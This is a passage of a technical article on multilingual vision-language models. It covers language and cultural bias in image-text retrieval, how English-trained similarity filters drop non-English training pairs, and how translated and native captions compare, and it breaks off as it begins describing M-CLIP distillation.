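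The table shows the percentage of pairs passed for a mid-sized SigLIP 2 and for MEXMA-SigLIP 2, which combines a SigLIP image encoder with a sentence encoder for 80 languages. It lists the languages in order of how much text they have in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages.

| Language | Web text (GB) | SigLIP 2 | MEXMA-SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | far more | 70.5 | 67.8 |
| Russian | 6,400 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
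| German | 1,655 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| Japanese | 1,650 | 51.1 | 64.2 |
| Italian | 794 | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Vietnamese | 343 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| Arabic | 315 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Ukrainian | 274 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Greek | 238 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Czech | 222 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Romanian | 200 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 130 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| Slovak | 92 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Azerbaijani | 29 | 42.7 | 65.7 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so MEXMA-SigLIP 2 does about equally well in every language. SigLIP 2 is slightly better in English and much worse in Azerbaijani and Japanese. A bigger model doesn't help, since the largest SigLIP 2 succeeds on only 38% of the Azerbaijani pairs.

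Across the 12 models that Manea and colleagues tested, accuracy in a language had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the amount of web text in that language, as measured by FineWeb2. That was the strongest link they found, ahead of the language's similarity to English (0.46) and the number of tokens per caption (0.30). The correlation with web text was 0.58 to 0.72 for the four versions of SigLIP 2 but only 0.21 for MEXMA-SigLIP 2, as expected given that its accuracy hardly varies between languages. These correlations are based on only 14 languages, and FineWeb2 is only a proxy for the models' training data.

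Japanese is the clear exception. It has as much web text as German, and SigLIP 2 splits its captions into 12.6 tokens on average, about as many as English captions (12.3). Neither a lack of data nor heavy token splitting can explain its low score. mSigLIP has the same weakness with Japanese captions, so the cause may be something the two models share.

The test measures language more than culture because the captions are translations and the photographs mostly show North American scenes. It also can't separate a model's mistakes from the effects of awkward translations, since nobody scored the translations' quality.

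In *PAMUK-BENCH*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,200 English prompts into six languages and used them to test models on tasks such as image search and captioning. Models did much worse outside English, but fine-tuning them on the benchmark's training examples closed most of the gap. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the models were trained, at least for everyday scenes in these languages.

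### When the wrong caption is in English

A collection may contain captions in several languages, as the web does. To see whether models favour some of them, Manea and colleagues gave each model an image with a correct caption in one language and a wrong one in another. For languages $x$ and $y$, the bias towards $x$ is

$$B(x,y) = P(\text{wrong } x \text{ beats right } y) - P(\text{wrong } y \text{ beats right } x)$$

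If a model is simply bad at the task, both kinds of mistake are equally common and $B$ is 0. Averaged over the 12 models, English had an advantage over all 13 other languages. The advantage was 5 percentage points over Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, 9 over German and 24 over Azerbaijani.

The preference for English was strongest in Gemma 3, one of the five models that generate text. English's advantage averaged only 2 to 5 points in the SigLIP 2 models and was 5 points in MEXMA-SigLIP 2. These models' bias against Japanese captions was more consistent.

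A small difference in similarity scores between languages is enough to cause such mistakes. Suppose the correct English caption has a similarity of 0.30 with an image and a wrong English caption has 0.28. If Azerbaijani captions generally score 0.03 lower, the correct Azerbaijani caption scores 0.27 and ranks below the wrong English one. The model could still rank two Azerbaijani captions correctly, because both would score 0.03 lower.

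The preference matters only when the captions are close in meaning. When the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, the models made few mistakes in any language. Some of the apparent preference comes from the translations. In one pair, the English captions describe a "small" and a "tiny" bird, a distinction that is less clear in other languages. The models chose the wrong English caption 161 times for this pair, but never for a pair describing a teddy bear and a bird.

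Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, searched a larger mixed pool, the XM3600 captions in all 36 languages. They measured how far the languages of the top ten captions depart from equal shares. If $q_l$ is the share of language $l$ in the top ten, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{l} \log\frac{1}{36\,q_l}$$

Ten captions can cover at most ten languages, so at least 26 of the shares are 0. These zeros would make the score infinite, so the researchers replace each one with a tiny constant, which their worked example implies is $10^{-9}$. The score therefore depends mostly on how many languages are missing, and even a top ten with ten different languages scores about 12.0.

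The original CLIP scored 15.4, which corresponds to about three languages in the top ten. The two M-CLIP models scored 12.7 and 12.8, or eight to nine languages. Newer embedding models built on generative vision-language models scored between 13.0 and 14.2. A second version of the score, which gives more weight to the highest ranks, changes these results by less than 0.02. Neither version measures whether the captions are correct. M-CLIP had at least one correct caption in the top five for 92 to 97% of images, compared with 51% for CLIP, so its variety of languages doesn't come from picking captions at random.

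### A Thai query for a train

When people search for images with text, the results can favour pictures from places where the query's language is spoken. To measure this, Saengsukhiran and colleagues built 3XCM, a collection of 11,724 images from 16 countries that show 138 general concepts, such as *train*, *food* and *wedding*. They selected the concepts from suggestions generated by Gemini, Google's language model. They collected the images with web searches such as "train Japan", in English and in the local language, and removed duplicates.

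In each trial, the model gets a query naming one concept and a set of three images. For the Thai word for *train*, the images might show a British train (the correct answer), a Thai dance and the Eiffel Tower. The set deliberately leaves out a Thai train, so the model has to choose between an image of the right object and an image from the country associated with the language.

Let $M_{\text{correct}}$ be the share of trials in which the right object wins, and $M_{\text{language}}$ the share in which the wrong object from the query language's country wins. The self-preference score is

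$$SP = \frac{M_{\text{language}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Random choices give about 1. The first three columns of figures are percentages of trials.

| Model | Right object | Wrong object, language's country | Unrelated image | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L/14 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Chinese CLIP, L/14 | 56.4 | 31.7 | 12.0 | 0.56 |
| M-CLIP, L/14 | 85.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| M-CLIP, B/16+ | 87.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.07 |
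| GME-Qwen2, 7B | 84.6 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| ColQwen2.5, 7B | 84.1 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Jina v4 | 87.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.08 |

The score mixes cultural bias with ordinary mistakes. A model that chose the correct image 80% of the time and split its mistakes evenly between the two wrong images would score 10/80, or 0.13, even though it had no preference for the language's country. GME-Qwen2 has the same score, but it picks the image from that country almost three times as often as the unrelated one. Jina v4 picks it 1.4 times as often. M-CLIP picks the two wrong images about equally often, so its mistakes show no overall preference for the language's country.

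CLIP's average combines very different results across languages. It chose the right object for 96% of American English queries but only 6% of Hindi queries. In 88% of the Hindi trials it chose the picture from India, far more than the third expected by chance. CLIP evidently associates the script with India without linking the word to the object it names. A single Russian letter in an English prompt had a similar effect in the image generators that Ventura and colleagues tested.

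The query's similarity to an image $x$ is roughly $c \cdot x + m \cdot x$, where $c$ is the word's content and $m$ is the shift shared by all text in its language. If Thai captions in the training data mostly accompany photographs from Thailand, $m \cdot x$ will tend to be higher for such photographs. If the model has learned the Thai word for *train*, $c \cdot x$ is large enough for a photograph of a British train to rank above Thai photographs without trains. If $c$ contains little useful information, the ranking depends mainly on $m \cdot x$.

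Yoruba is difficult for all the models, but for different reasons. M-CLIP's L/14 version, which was not trained on captions translated into Yoruba, found the right object in 40% of trials. It chose the unrelated image in 35% and the Nigerian one in 25%, so it mostly hasn't learned the words. GME-Qwen2 chose the Nigerian image in 56% of trials and the unrelated one in 15%. It has learned the words about as poorly, but it is also strongly biased toward Nigerian images.

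Rewording the query doesn't remove the bias. Longer requests, such as asking for a picture of a train for a homework assignment, lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6 to 9%. Instructing the models built on generative systems to focus on meaning rather than the text's language made little difference.

### Language clusters and bias

Saengsukhiran and colleagues also asked whether a language shows more bias when its embeddings lie apart from those of other languages. They used the silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be the average distance to other texts in the same language and $b$ the average distance to texts in the nearest other language. The silhouette is

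$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average for a language is close to 1 if the language forms a tight cluster of its own, and around 0 or below if it mixes with others.

The researchers correlated this score with self-preference across the 16 countries, separately for each of seven models. The correlation averaged 0.68, compared with 0.18 for the clustering of each country's images. This suggests that the bias arises mostly in the text encoder.

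But 0.68 is an average of very different correlations, from −0.26 for Chinese CLIP to 0.98 for one version of M-CLIP. The 0.98 comes almost entirely from one outlier, Yoruba, which has a silhouette of 0.49 and a self-preference of 0.66. All the other languages have silhouettes of about −0.2 and self-preference scores of 0.10 or less. CLIP's 0.83 is more convincing, because Arabic, Thai, Hindi and Chinese all form separate clusters and show strong bias. In Chinese CLIP, the Arabic and Hindi texts are the most biased even though they mix with those of other languages.

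The correlation also can't show that separation causes bias, because a model that has learned a language poorly could have both. A direct test would be to subtract the language centroid from each query and repeat the trials. If the shift $m$ pulls Thai queries towards Thailand, the bias should shrink. If the model hasn't learned the words, its choices after the subtraction would be roughly random.

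### Asking for a Japanese train in Thai

Users can also say which country they want. In a harder version of 3XCM, the query is the Thai phrase for "train of Japan" and the model chooses from six images: a Japanese train, a Thai train, a train from a third country, something else from Japan, something else from Thailand and an unrelated picture. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

M-CLIP did best, choosing the right image in 78% of trials with its L/14 version and 73% with B/16+. Jina v4 was right in 58%, the other new embedders in 55 to 63%, and CLIP in 43%. The new embedders' most common mistake was choosing the right object from the query language's country. Jina v4 made this mistake in 20% of trials and chose the object from a third country in 14%. For M-CLIP, the difference between the rates of these two mistakes was not statistically significant.

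CLIP and the L/14 version of M-CLIP were both right about 80% of the time with American English queries, as expected, since M-CLIP learned to copy that CLIP model's text embeddings. With Thai queries, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.8% because it chose pictures from Thailand in 97% of trials, while M-CLIP's was still 77%. Copying the English embeddings evidently connected Thai text to what CLIP had already learned about Japanese trains.

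Jina v4's average is lower mostly because it is worse at combining an object with a country, even in English. It was right in 62% of trials with American English queries and 57% with Thai ones, a decline about as small as M-CLIP's. With Swahili queries, however, it was right in only 39%, compared with 70% for M-CLIP.

The effect of naming the country depends on the concept. In GME-Qwen2, it raised the similarity to the correct image most for maps, coins and banknotes, which differ visibly between countries, but lowered it for taxis, shopping malls and bakeries.

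### Does better alignment make a model less precise about culture?

Ventura and colleagues concluded from their image generators that explicitly aligning languages removes some cultural information. In 3XCM, the models with explicitly aligned text encoders are the best at following a request for a particular country. These findings are compatible because Ventura and colleagues relied partly on a word's language to suggest a culture, whereas the harder 3XCM queries name the country. Alignment can weaken the cultural association of a word's language while making it easier for a model to use a country's name in any language.

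This removes only part of the supposed conflict between language neutrality and cultural awareness. 3XCM counts a preference for the query language's country as a mistake, which is reasonable when a Thai query for a train returns a Thai dance instead of a British train. It doesn't test what a Thai speaker should get for *house* or *breakfast* when both Thai and foreign examples are available.

3XCM also provides little evidence about words like *yalı*, because it deliberately uses concepts that exist in every country. A model could successfully combine *house* with *Turkey* without knowing that a *yalı* is a Bosphorus mansion.

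Countries are also a crude substitute for cultures, as Saengsukhiran and colleagues acknowledge. Hindi stands for all of India and Yoruba for all of Nigeria, and the benchmark leaves out regional cultures, migrants and people who belong to several cultures. Spanish queries represent Spain in one set of trials and Argentina in another. The benchmark counts a picture as correct for a country if a search engine returned it for the country's name. If web pages mostly use *Kenya* with pictures of safaris and traditional clothing, a model can score well by learning the same stereotype.

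### Photographs of ordinary homes

Dollar Street is a better source of images of everyday life. It contains 38,479 photographs of objects and activities in homes in 63 countries, with each household's income. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2025) used it to test whether queries in the local language find pictures that English queries miss.

The search experiment used NLLB-SigLIP with prompts such as "This is a photo of cutlery". For a topic with $N$ photographs in the collection, the measure was how many of each country's photographs of that topic ranked in the top $N$ results. For homes in the lower half of the income range, English prompts found 30.3% of these photographs on average, and prompts in the local language found 26.9%. Local-language prompts did worse in 35 of 39 countries. The exceptions were Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania, where they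 did better by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

The usual local language was also rarely the best of the 28 non-English languages tested. It found more of the country's photographs than any of the others only in Indonesia and Pakistan. If prompts in the local language added useful information about what local homes look like, that language should have done best in more countries. But the prompts were machine-translated, so translation errors may explain part of the loss.

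Adding a country's name to the English prompt, as in "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon," worked much better. It raised the average for lower-income homes from 29.5% to 41.2%, with gains in 38 of 42 countries. Cameroon's figure rose from 31% to 51%. The results now included pit latrines in searches for toilets and leaves used as toilet paper, which the plain English prompts had missed.

Part of this gain comes from reordering the results. The search returns a fixed number of images, so moving Cameroonian photographs up pushes others out, whether or not the model has become better at recognising cutlery. When Nwatu and colleagues added the names of low-income countries, the share of images found rose by 9.7 percentage points for the poorest homes and fell by 22.5 points for the richest. Adding the country helps someone looking for kitchens in Cameroon, but a search service that added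 it to every Cameroonian user's query would make it harder for those users to find pictures of wealthier homes, including those in Cameroon.

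## What misalignment does to non-English training data

The similarity score that ranks photographs in a search also helps decide which photographs the next model learns from. CLIP-style models train on images from web pages, each paired with the text that the page's author attached to it. Much of that text is a file name, a string of keywords or an advertisement. Developers therefore run every pair through an existing CLIP-style model and keep only the pairs with a high cosine similarity, a step called similarity filtering. If $x_i$ is the embedding of an image, $y_i$ that of its text and $t$ the threshold, pair $i$ stays in the training set only if

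$$x_i \cdot y_i \ge t$$

Misalignment can cause this selection to drop non-English pairs. If the scoring model doesn't connect a term with its image, it gives the pair a low similarity score and the filter removes it. Misalignment can also slow later learning, because a term that lies far from its translation gains little from what the model has learned in the other language, so the model needs more examples of that term.

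### One photograph, three captions

Suppose a Japanese birdwatcher posts a photograph of a green pheasant, *kiji* in Japanese, standing in a rice field. The filter's threshold is 0.28. The table shows invented similarity scores between the photograph and three captions.

| Caption | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English: "A green pheasant in a rice field" | 0.33 | kept |
| Japanese: 田んぼのキジ | 0.19 | dropped |
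| The Japanese caption translated: "A pheasant in a rice field" | 0.31 | kept |

All three rows use the same photograph, so the differences come only from the text. The birdwatcher wrote in Japanese, and the English caption is included only for comparison. In practice, the filter drops both the birdwatcher's caption and the photograph. The next model is then trained on one fewer photograph of a green pheasant, which makes it slightly worse at recognising the bird in any language.

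Translating the caption into English before filtering keeps the pair in the dataset, provided the program translates the bird's name correctly. If it leaves the name untranslated, as in "Kiji in a rice field", the similarity might be only 0.24, and the filter would still drop the pair.

Suppose the Japanese pair is kept, and the new model has already been trained on thousands of pheasant photographs with English captions. If キジ lies close to *pheasant* in the model's embedding space, it already matches those photographs, and the model can learn from the new pair how the green species differs from the common one. Otherwise, the model has to use the first few pairs to learn that キジ means a bird.

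### What English-trained filters keep

The threshold of 0.28 is a real one, which the creators of the LAION-5B collection used for English captions. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined a similar filter. They applied the original CLIP to 12.8 million web pairs and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, a language detector classified 35.5% of the texts as English, and 48% of those passed. It follows that only about 20% of the other pairs passed, and that English's share rose to

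$$\frac{0.355 \times 0.48}{0.30} \approx 57\%$$

After English, the languages whose pairs passed the filter most often included Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese, all written in the Latin alphabet. Languages rarer in the unfiltered data also tended to lose a larger share of their pairs, so the filter made an existing imbalance worse.

These pass rates don't prove that the filter made mistakes. Web authors in some countries may write better image descriptions than those in others, and a good filter should then keep more of their pairs. Stock photo sites, which sell images by describing them accurately, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western websites shrank but didn't disappear, so language seems to explain much of it.

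*LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced the dataset of the same name, warns that filtering by cosine similarity may exacerbate biases that CLIP already has. Some filters exclude other languages without relying on a biased score. One method in *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing ways to filter training data, starts by removing every caption that a detector doesn't classify as English.

A separate threshold for each language would help with part of the problem. *FineWeb2* (2025), which prepares web text in many languages, compared several ways to set such thresholds. One method removes the same share of data in every language as the English threshold removes in English. Applied to image-text pairs, this would correct for a language whose captions all score too low, but it wouldn't help individual terms that score even lower than the rest of their language. If the Japanese threshold fell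 to 0.20, a train with a Japanese caption might pass with 0.24, but the pheasant would still fail with 0.19.

Another option is to filter with a multilingual model, which should make much smaller errors. In the street scenes that de Curtò and colleagues studied, nouns in low-resource languages kept 91% of their English similarity on average. Even this loss could cause a caption near the threshold to be rejected. If an English caption scored 0.30, a translation that kept 91% of that score would get 0.273 and fall just below a threshold of 0.28. This calculation is only a rough guide, since the study compared nouns with parts of an image, while web captions describe whole images.

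### Translating the captions before filtering

If a filter drops good image-caption pairs because of their language, translating the captions into English first should help it keep them. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, using 128 million pairs from the web. They translated every caption with a small version of NLLB, scored the pairs with a CLIP-style model built for filtering, and trained new CLIP models from scratch on the highest-scoring pairs. Each new model saw 128 million examples, including repeats.

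English captions made up about a third of the collection but 58% of the top-scoring fifth. After translation, captions that were originally in English made up 43% of the top fifth. Russian and Japanese were not among the 20 most common languages in the top fifth before translation, but they ranked fifth and eighth afterwards.

The two selections shared about two-thirds of their images. Translation brought in 8.2 million non-English pairs that the filter would otherwise have dropped, and pushed out 4.2 million English ones. It also pushed out 4.3 million non-English pairs, perhaps because of bad translations. The translation program turned a Dutch caption about a hanging decoration into "a pending decoration" and lost the word for a phone case in a French one.

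The language labels also contain mistakes, such as the detector classifying "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese. By its labels, Cantonese was the third most common language in the top fifth before translation, so such errors are probably frequent, and English's true share was probably above 58%.

Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the trained models on 38 tests, including ImageNet and GeoDE. GeoDE contains 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of everyday objects from six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. People in those regions supplied the photographs for the dataset, so the images are less likely than web images to show what tourists or advertisers find interesting. Worst-region accuracy is a model's accuracy in the region where it scores lowest. The table gives the results in percent.

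| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered with original captions | 25.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Translated before filtering | 25.6 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Only captions originally in English | 16.0 | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| First and third sets combined | 51.2 | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

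In the control (second row), translating the captions of pairs already selected lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points, probably because of translation errors. It should have raised accuracy if the models simply learned better from English text. Translating before filtering (third row) raised accuracy by 1.3 points despite the same kind of errors. Both models trained on translated captions, so the 2.5-point difference must come from which pairs the filter selected.

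Selecting different pairs changes both the images and the captions. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate these effects by keeping the images selected after translation and having a captioning model, BLIP2, write new English captions. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 32.9% to 28.3%, which suggests that the new images alone aren't enough. But BLIP2 had seen little multilingual data and may have described the non-English images badly. A more direct test, which Nguyen and colleagues did not include, would select pairs by their translated captions and then train on the original captions.

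English and non-English data differ in the content of both their images and their captions. A simple classifier could tell images with English captions from images with non-English ones 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On MAUVE, a measure of the similarity between two collections of text that runs from 0 to 1, two samples of translated non-English captions scored 0.96. Translated non-English captions and English captions put through the same translation program scored only 0.62.

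Translating captions before filtering also helped when the original CLIP did the filtering, raising ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 29.2%. The advantage was smaller after ten times as much training, when the best ImageNet result was 42.7% with translated captions and 42.3% with the original ones. Training on both sets together raised accuracy to 45.6%.

On GeoDE, Africa gained the most, 5.5 points in a comparison of the top 30% of pairs. African languages made up only a small part of the training data, so the gain can't have come mainly from captions in those languages. Perhaps stoves and houses in photographs from Vietnam or Brazil look more like African ones than those on English web pages do.

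Captions in any language also rarely mention certain things. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested the model from Nguyen and colleagues on types of reasoning that image captions tend to leave out. The model did worse than an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained only on English LAION captions. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages leave out the same kinds of information, but the two models' training data also differed in ways other than language.

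The filters in these experiments were built mainly on English text, so the results show what happens when a filter handles whole languages badly. Nguyen and colleagues give *kiji* and *yalı* as examples of concepts missing from high-scoring English data, but they didn't measure whether the filter dropped such terms more often than ordinary Japanese or Turkish words.

### English pages or the whole web

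In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) examined a cruder selection method that removes every pair without an English caption. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of a Google web collection: the English pairs alone, all pairs with their original captions, and all pairs with the non-English captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion examples during training, and they trained three models per version to check how much the results varied by chance.

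The tests included 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries, and MaRVL, a set of concepts and images chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. All results are accuracies in percent.

| Test | English pairs only | All languages, original captions | All languages, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
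| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Country of a GeoDE photo | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, its accuracy was 32.5 points lower for the poorest homes than for the richest. Training on translated global data reduced this gap to 27.4 points. Apart from landmarks, accuracy in naming things improved by only one or two points.

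ImageNet accuracy fell with global data, whereas it rose in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. The amount of English data probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only model had 16 million pairs and saw each about eight times, so new pairs from other languages were valuable. Google's collection contains billions of pairs, and replacing some of the English ones with pairs from elsewhere gives the model fewer examples of the kinds of images in ImageNet.

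Pouget and colleagues avoided the loss on ImageNet by training first on translated global data and then on English pairs. With half the training on each, the model reached 70.7% on ImageNet and 45.3% on landmarks. Both scores were slightly better than with English-only training, but most of the improvement on landmarks from global data was lost. The results also held when a similarity filter trained on global data removed about 60% of the pairs.

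The two global versions also provide some evidence about learning, because they contain the same images and differ only in caption language. On the landmark test, which uses English names, the original captions raised accuracy by 2.3 points over English-only training, and the translated captions raised it by 5.6. Evidently, not everything a model learns about the Milad Tower from Persian captions transfers to its English name.

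The last row of the table supports this reading. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a photo's country from its image embedding, using up to 25 examples per country and no text. It did as well with the model trained on the original captions as with the one trained on translations. The image encoder had therefore learned about as much from captions in many languages as from translated ones, so the loss must be largely on the text side.

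Some of the 3.3-point difference on landmarks comes from the model getting more practice with English in general when it trains on translated captions, which also raised its ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers also didn't measure how far each landmark's English name was from its name in the local language. The result fits the idea that misalignment slows learning, but it doesn't test that idea directly.

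### From one billion pairs to 100 billion

Rare terms benefit from larger collections. If 1,000 of the 100 billion pairs in WebLI-100B show a *yalı*, a random sample of 10 billion contains about 100 of them, and a sample of one billion contains about ten. Wang and colleagues compared these three sizes with equal amounts of training, so training on the smallest sample would repeat the same ten mansion pairs about a hundred times each.

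The table gives the accuracy of their largest model in percent. For the location tests, a classifier learned to identify where photographs were taken, using ten examples per country.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Dollar Street, location | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, country | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
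| Dollar Street, objects | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs barely improved ImageNet accuracy but raised accuracy in locating Dollar Street homes by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that very large collections matter most for cultural diversity, but this is true mainly of the location tests, which use only the image embeddings. Accuracy in naming landmarks and household objects rose by little more than a point, hardly more than on ImageNet. The extra data clearly taught the model what homes in different countries look like, but helped it much less with naming the objects in them.

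They also tested whether filtering removes this variety. They compared three sets of five billion English pairs, one selected by the original CLIP, one by another model, and one at random. CLIP's selection gave the best results on Western-oriented tests such as ImageNet, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on the culturally diverse tests.

All three sets were in English, so a failure to handle foreign languages can't explain the loss. The filters must have removed useful English pairs as well, possibly including captions such as "a yali on the Bosphorus" whose key word was rare in the scoring model's training data. They could also have reduced the variety of the data by scoring professional photographs higher, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

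### Native and translated Japanese captions

Developers who want more Japanese training data can collect it from Japanese websites or translate English captions. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *WAON*. They collected 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages and filtered them with SigLIP 2, setting a lenient threshold of 0.1 after checking pairs by hand. They also built a test with 1,870 images of 374 things associated with Japan, such as Tokyo Tower and the Shiba Inu.

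SigLIP 2 scored 87.8% on this test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on WAON raised its accuracy to 95.1%, while fine-tuning on a much larger set of captions translated from English lowered it to 76.8%. The model still learned everyday Japanese from the translated captions: its Recall@1 for the Japanese captions in XM3600 rose from 38.3% to 73.8%, about the same as with WAON.

These datasets differed in size and filtering, so Sugiura and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10 million pairs from each, all filtered with SigLIP 2. They added ReLAION's Japanese subset, which is another native collection. They also fine-tuned the original CLIP, whose training data contained almost no Japanese. The table shows percent accuracy with Japanese labels.

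| Fine-tuning data | SigLIP 2, Japanese culture | SigLIP 2, ImageNet | CLIP, Japanese culture | CLIP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 48.1 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| WAON (native) | 91.6 | 47.9 | 70.2 | 23.2 |
| ReLAION (native) | 90.6 | 46.3 | 65.2 | 19.7 |
| ReLAION (translated from English) | 85.7 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 29.0 |

Translated captions hurt only the model that was already good at Japanese culture. CLIP gained 28 points from them, but about twice as much from native captions. The simplest explanation is that English web pages rarely show Japanese things. In the samples of 10 million pairs, the median term among the test's 374 appeared in 67 translated captions, compared with 608 captions in WAON and 820 of ReLAION's native captions.

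This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose models improved with translated data, but the translations went in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues translated captions from Japanese and other non-English websites into English, so the photograph of the pheasant stayed in the data and gained an English caption. Sugiura and colleagues tested captions translated into Japanese from English websites. Translating those captions adds no photographs like the pheasant one, however good the translation is. In both studies, pairs from non-English websites helped with images from outside the English-speaking world.

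A translated caption can miss what a native speaker would mention about the same image. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) found that people describing an image in different languages mention different concepts. *MELLA* (2025), a dataset for generative models in eight languages, uses native web captions for cultural knowledge and translated text for detailed descriptions of what is visible. A strong model first writes those descriptions in English, where it is most reliable.

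Translated data can also be the better choice when the task is less tied to a culture. Manea and Libovický (2025, *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer*) adapted vision-language encoders to other languages using texts and their translations. Machine translations of the task's training data worked best on average, but authentic caption-like translations did better in some languages.

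WAON also offers a small test of selection with a multilingual filter. ReLAION's Japanese subset was filtered with mCLIP, a model trained largely on translated English captions. Sugiura and colleagues suspected that mCLIP had dropped some specifically Japanese pairs. If it had dropped many, ReLAION should have remained clearly worse than WAON, because filtering the rest again with SigLIP 2 couldn't bring them back. With SigLIP 2 as the starting model, ReLAION was only one point behind WAON, and its captions named the Japanese terms more often. With CLIP as the starting model, it was five points behind. The mCLIP filter may have caused some of that gap, but the collections also come from different periods of the web.

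### Can native data repair the misalignment?

Developers may not need to worry about alignment, because contrastive training on native pairs creates it. Each correct pair moves a word closer to its image, and enough of them should bring キジ to the same photographs as *green pheasant*. CLIP's rise from 12.2% to 70.2% after training on 10 million pairs, each seen about eight times, supports this, since the model used no translations. The improvement in Telugu retrieval with larger samples of WebLI also supports it.

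This works for Japanese because the Japanese web is large. Low-resource languages have far fewer pairs, and an English-trained filter would remove most of them. In the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, about 37% of English pairs ranked in the top fifth, compared with only 12% of non-English pairs. Filtering can therefore remove the training data that would help a model correct the misalignment.

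Starting from a better-aligned model also seems to reduce the amount of training data needed. With the same 10 million WAON pairs, SigLIP 2 reached 91.6% and CLIP only 70.2%. SigLIP 2 had already been trained on many Japanese captions, but it also differs from CLIP in other ways, so its better alignment may account for only part of the 21-point gap.

Sugiura and colleagues tested whether Japanese labels match the right images, but not whether the labels lie close to their English translations. Fine-tuning on Japanese image-text pairs alone could improve the match with images without bringing the labels closer to their translations, because the training never directly compares the two languages. More native-language pairs also would not help with cases like *Germany* and *Deutschland*, where the images themselves differ.

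### Which links have evidence

Researchers have measured the effects of filtering at the level of whole languages. Filters trained on English keep a larger share of English pairs than of non-English pairs. Translating captions into English before filtering changes which pairs they keep, and models trained on the new selection do better on ImageNet and GeoDE. We infer that filters drop culture-specific terms more often than other words in the same language, and that multilingual filters do the same on a smaller scale.

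Researchers could test whether misalignment causes these losses by using a few hundred Japanese terms, half of them culture-specific and half ordinary nouns of similar frequency and token count. Native speakers would pick out correct image-text pairs from the web for each term, and a multilingual CLIP model would score them. If misalignment is the cause, correct pairs should fail the filter more often for terms whose embeddings lie far from those of their translations, both among the culture-specific terms and among the ordinary nouns.

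The evidence that misalignment affects learning is weaker, and comes mainly from Pouget and colleagues' results on landmarks and the difference between SigLIP 2 and CLIP. A direct test would start with two copies of one model and use text alone to bring キジ (pheasant) and other terms close to their translations in only one copy. Both copies would then train on the same native image-text pairs. If alignment helps, the aligned copy should need fewer pheasant photographs to reach the same accuracy.

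It is also unknown how the bias develops when each new model filters the data for the next. A model trained on few images of green pheasants should give such images lower scores, so its successor would be trained on even fewer. None of these experiments went beyond one round of filtering and training, and a developer could interrupt the cycle at any point by switching to a better filter.

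## Teaching a multilingual text encoder to copy the English one

If a good English model already exists, developers can bring キジ (pheasant) close to its translations without using photographs. They train another text encoder to give キジ the same vector that the English model gives *pheasant*. In this method, called distillation, a new encoder (the student) learns to reproduce the embeddings of an existing one (the teacher). Distillation takes little compute and aligns languages closely, but the student also copies the English model's errors.

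### How M-CLIP learns without images

Carlsson, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP*, built the first M-CLIP models in this way. Each training example goes through four steps:

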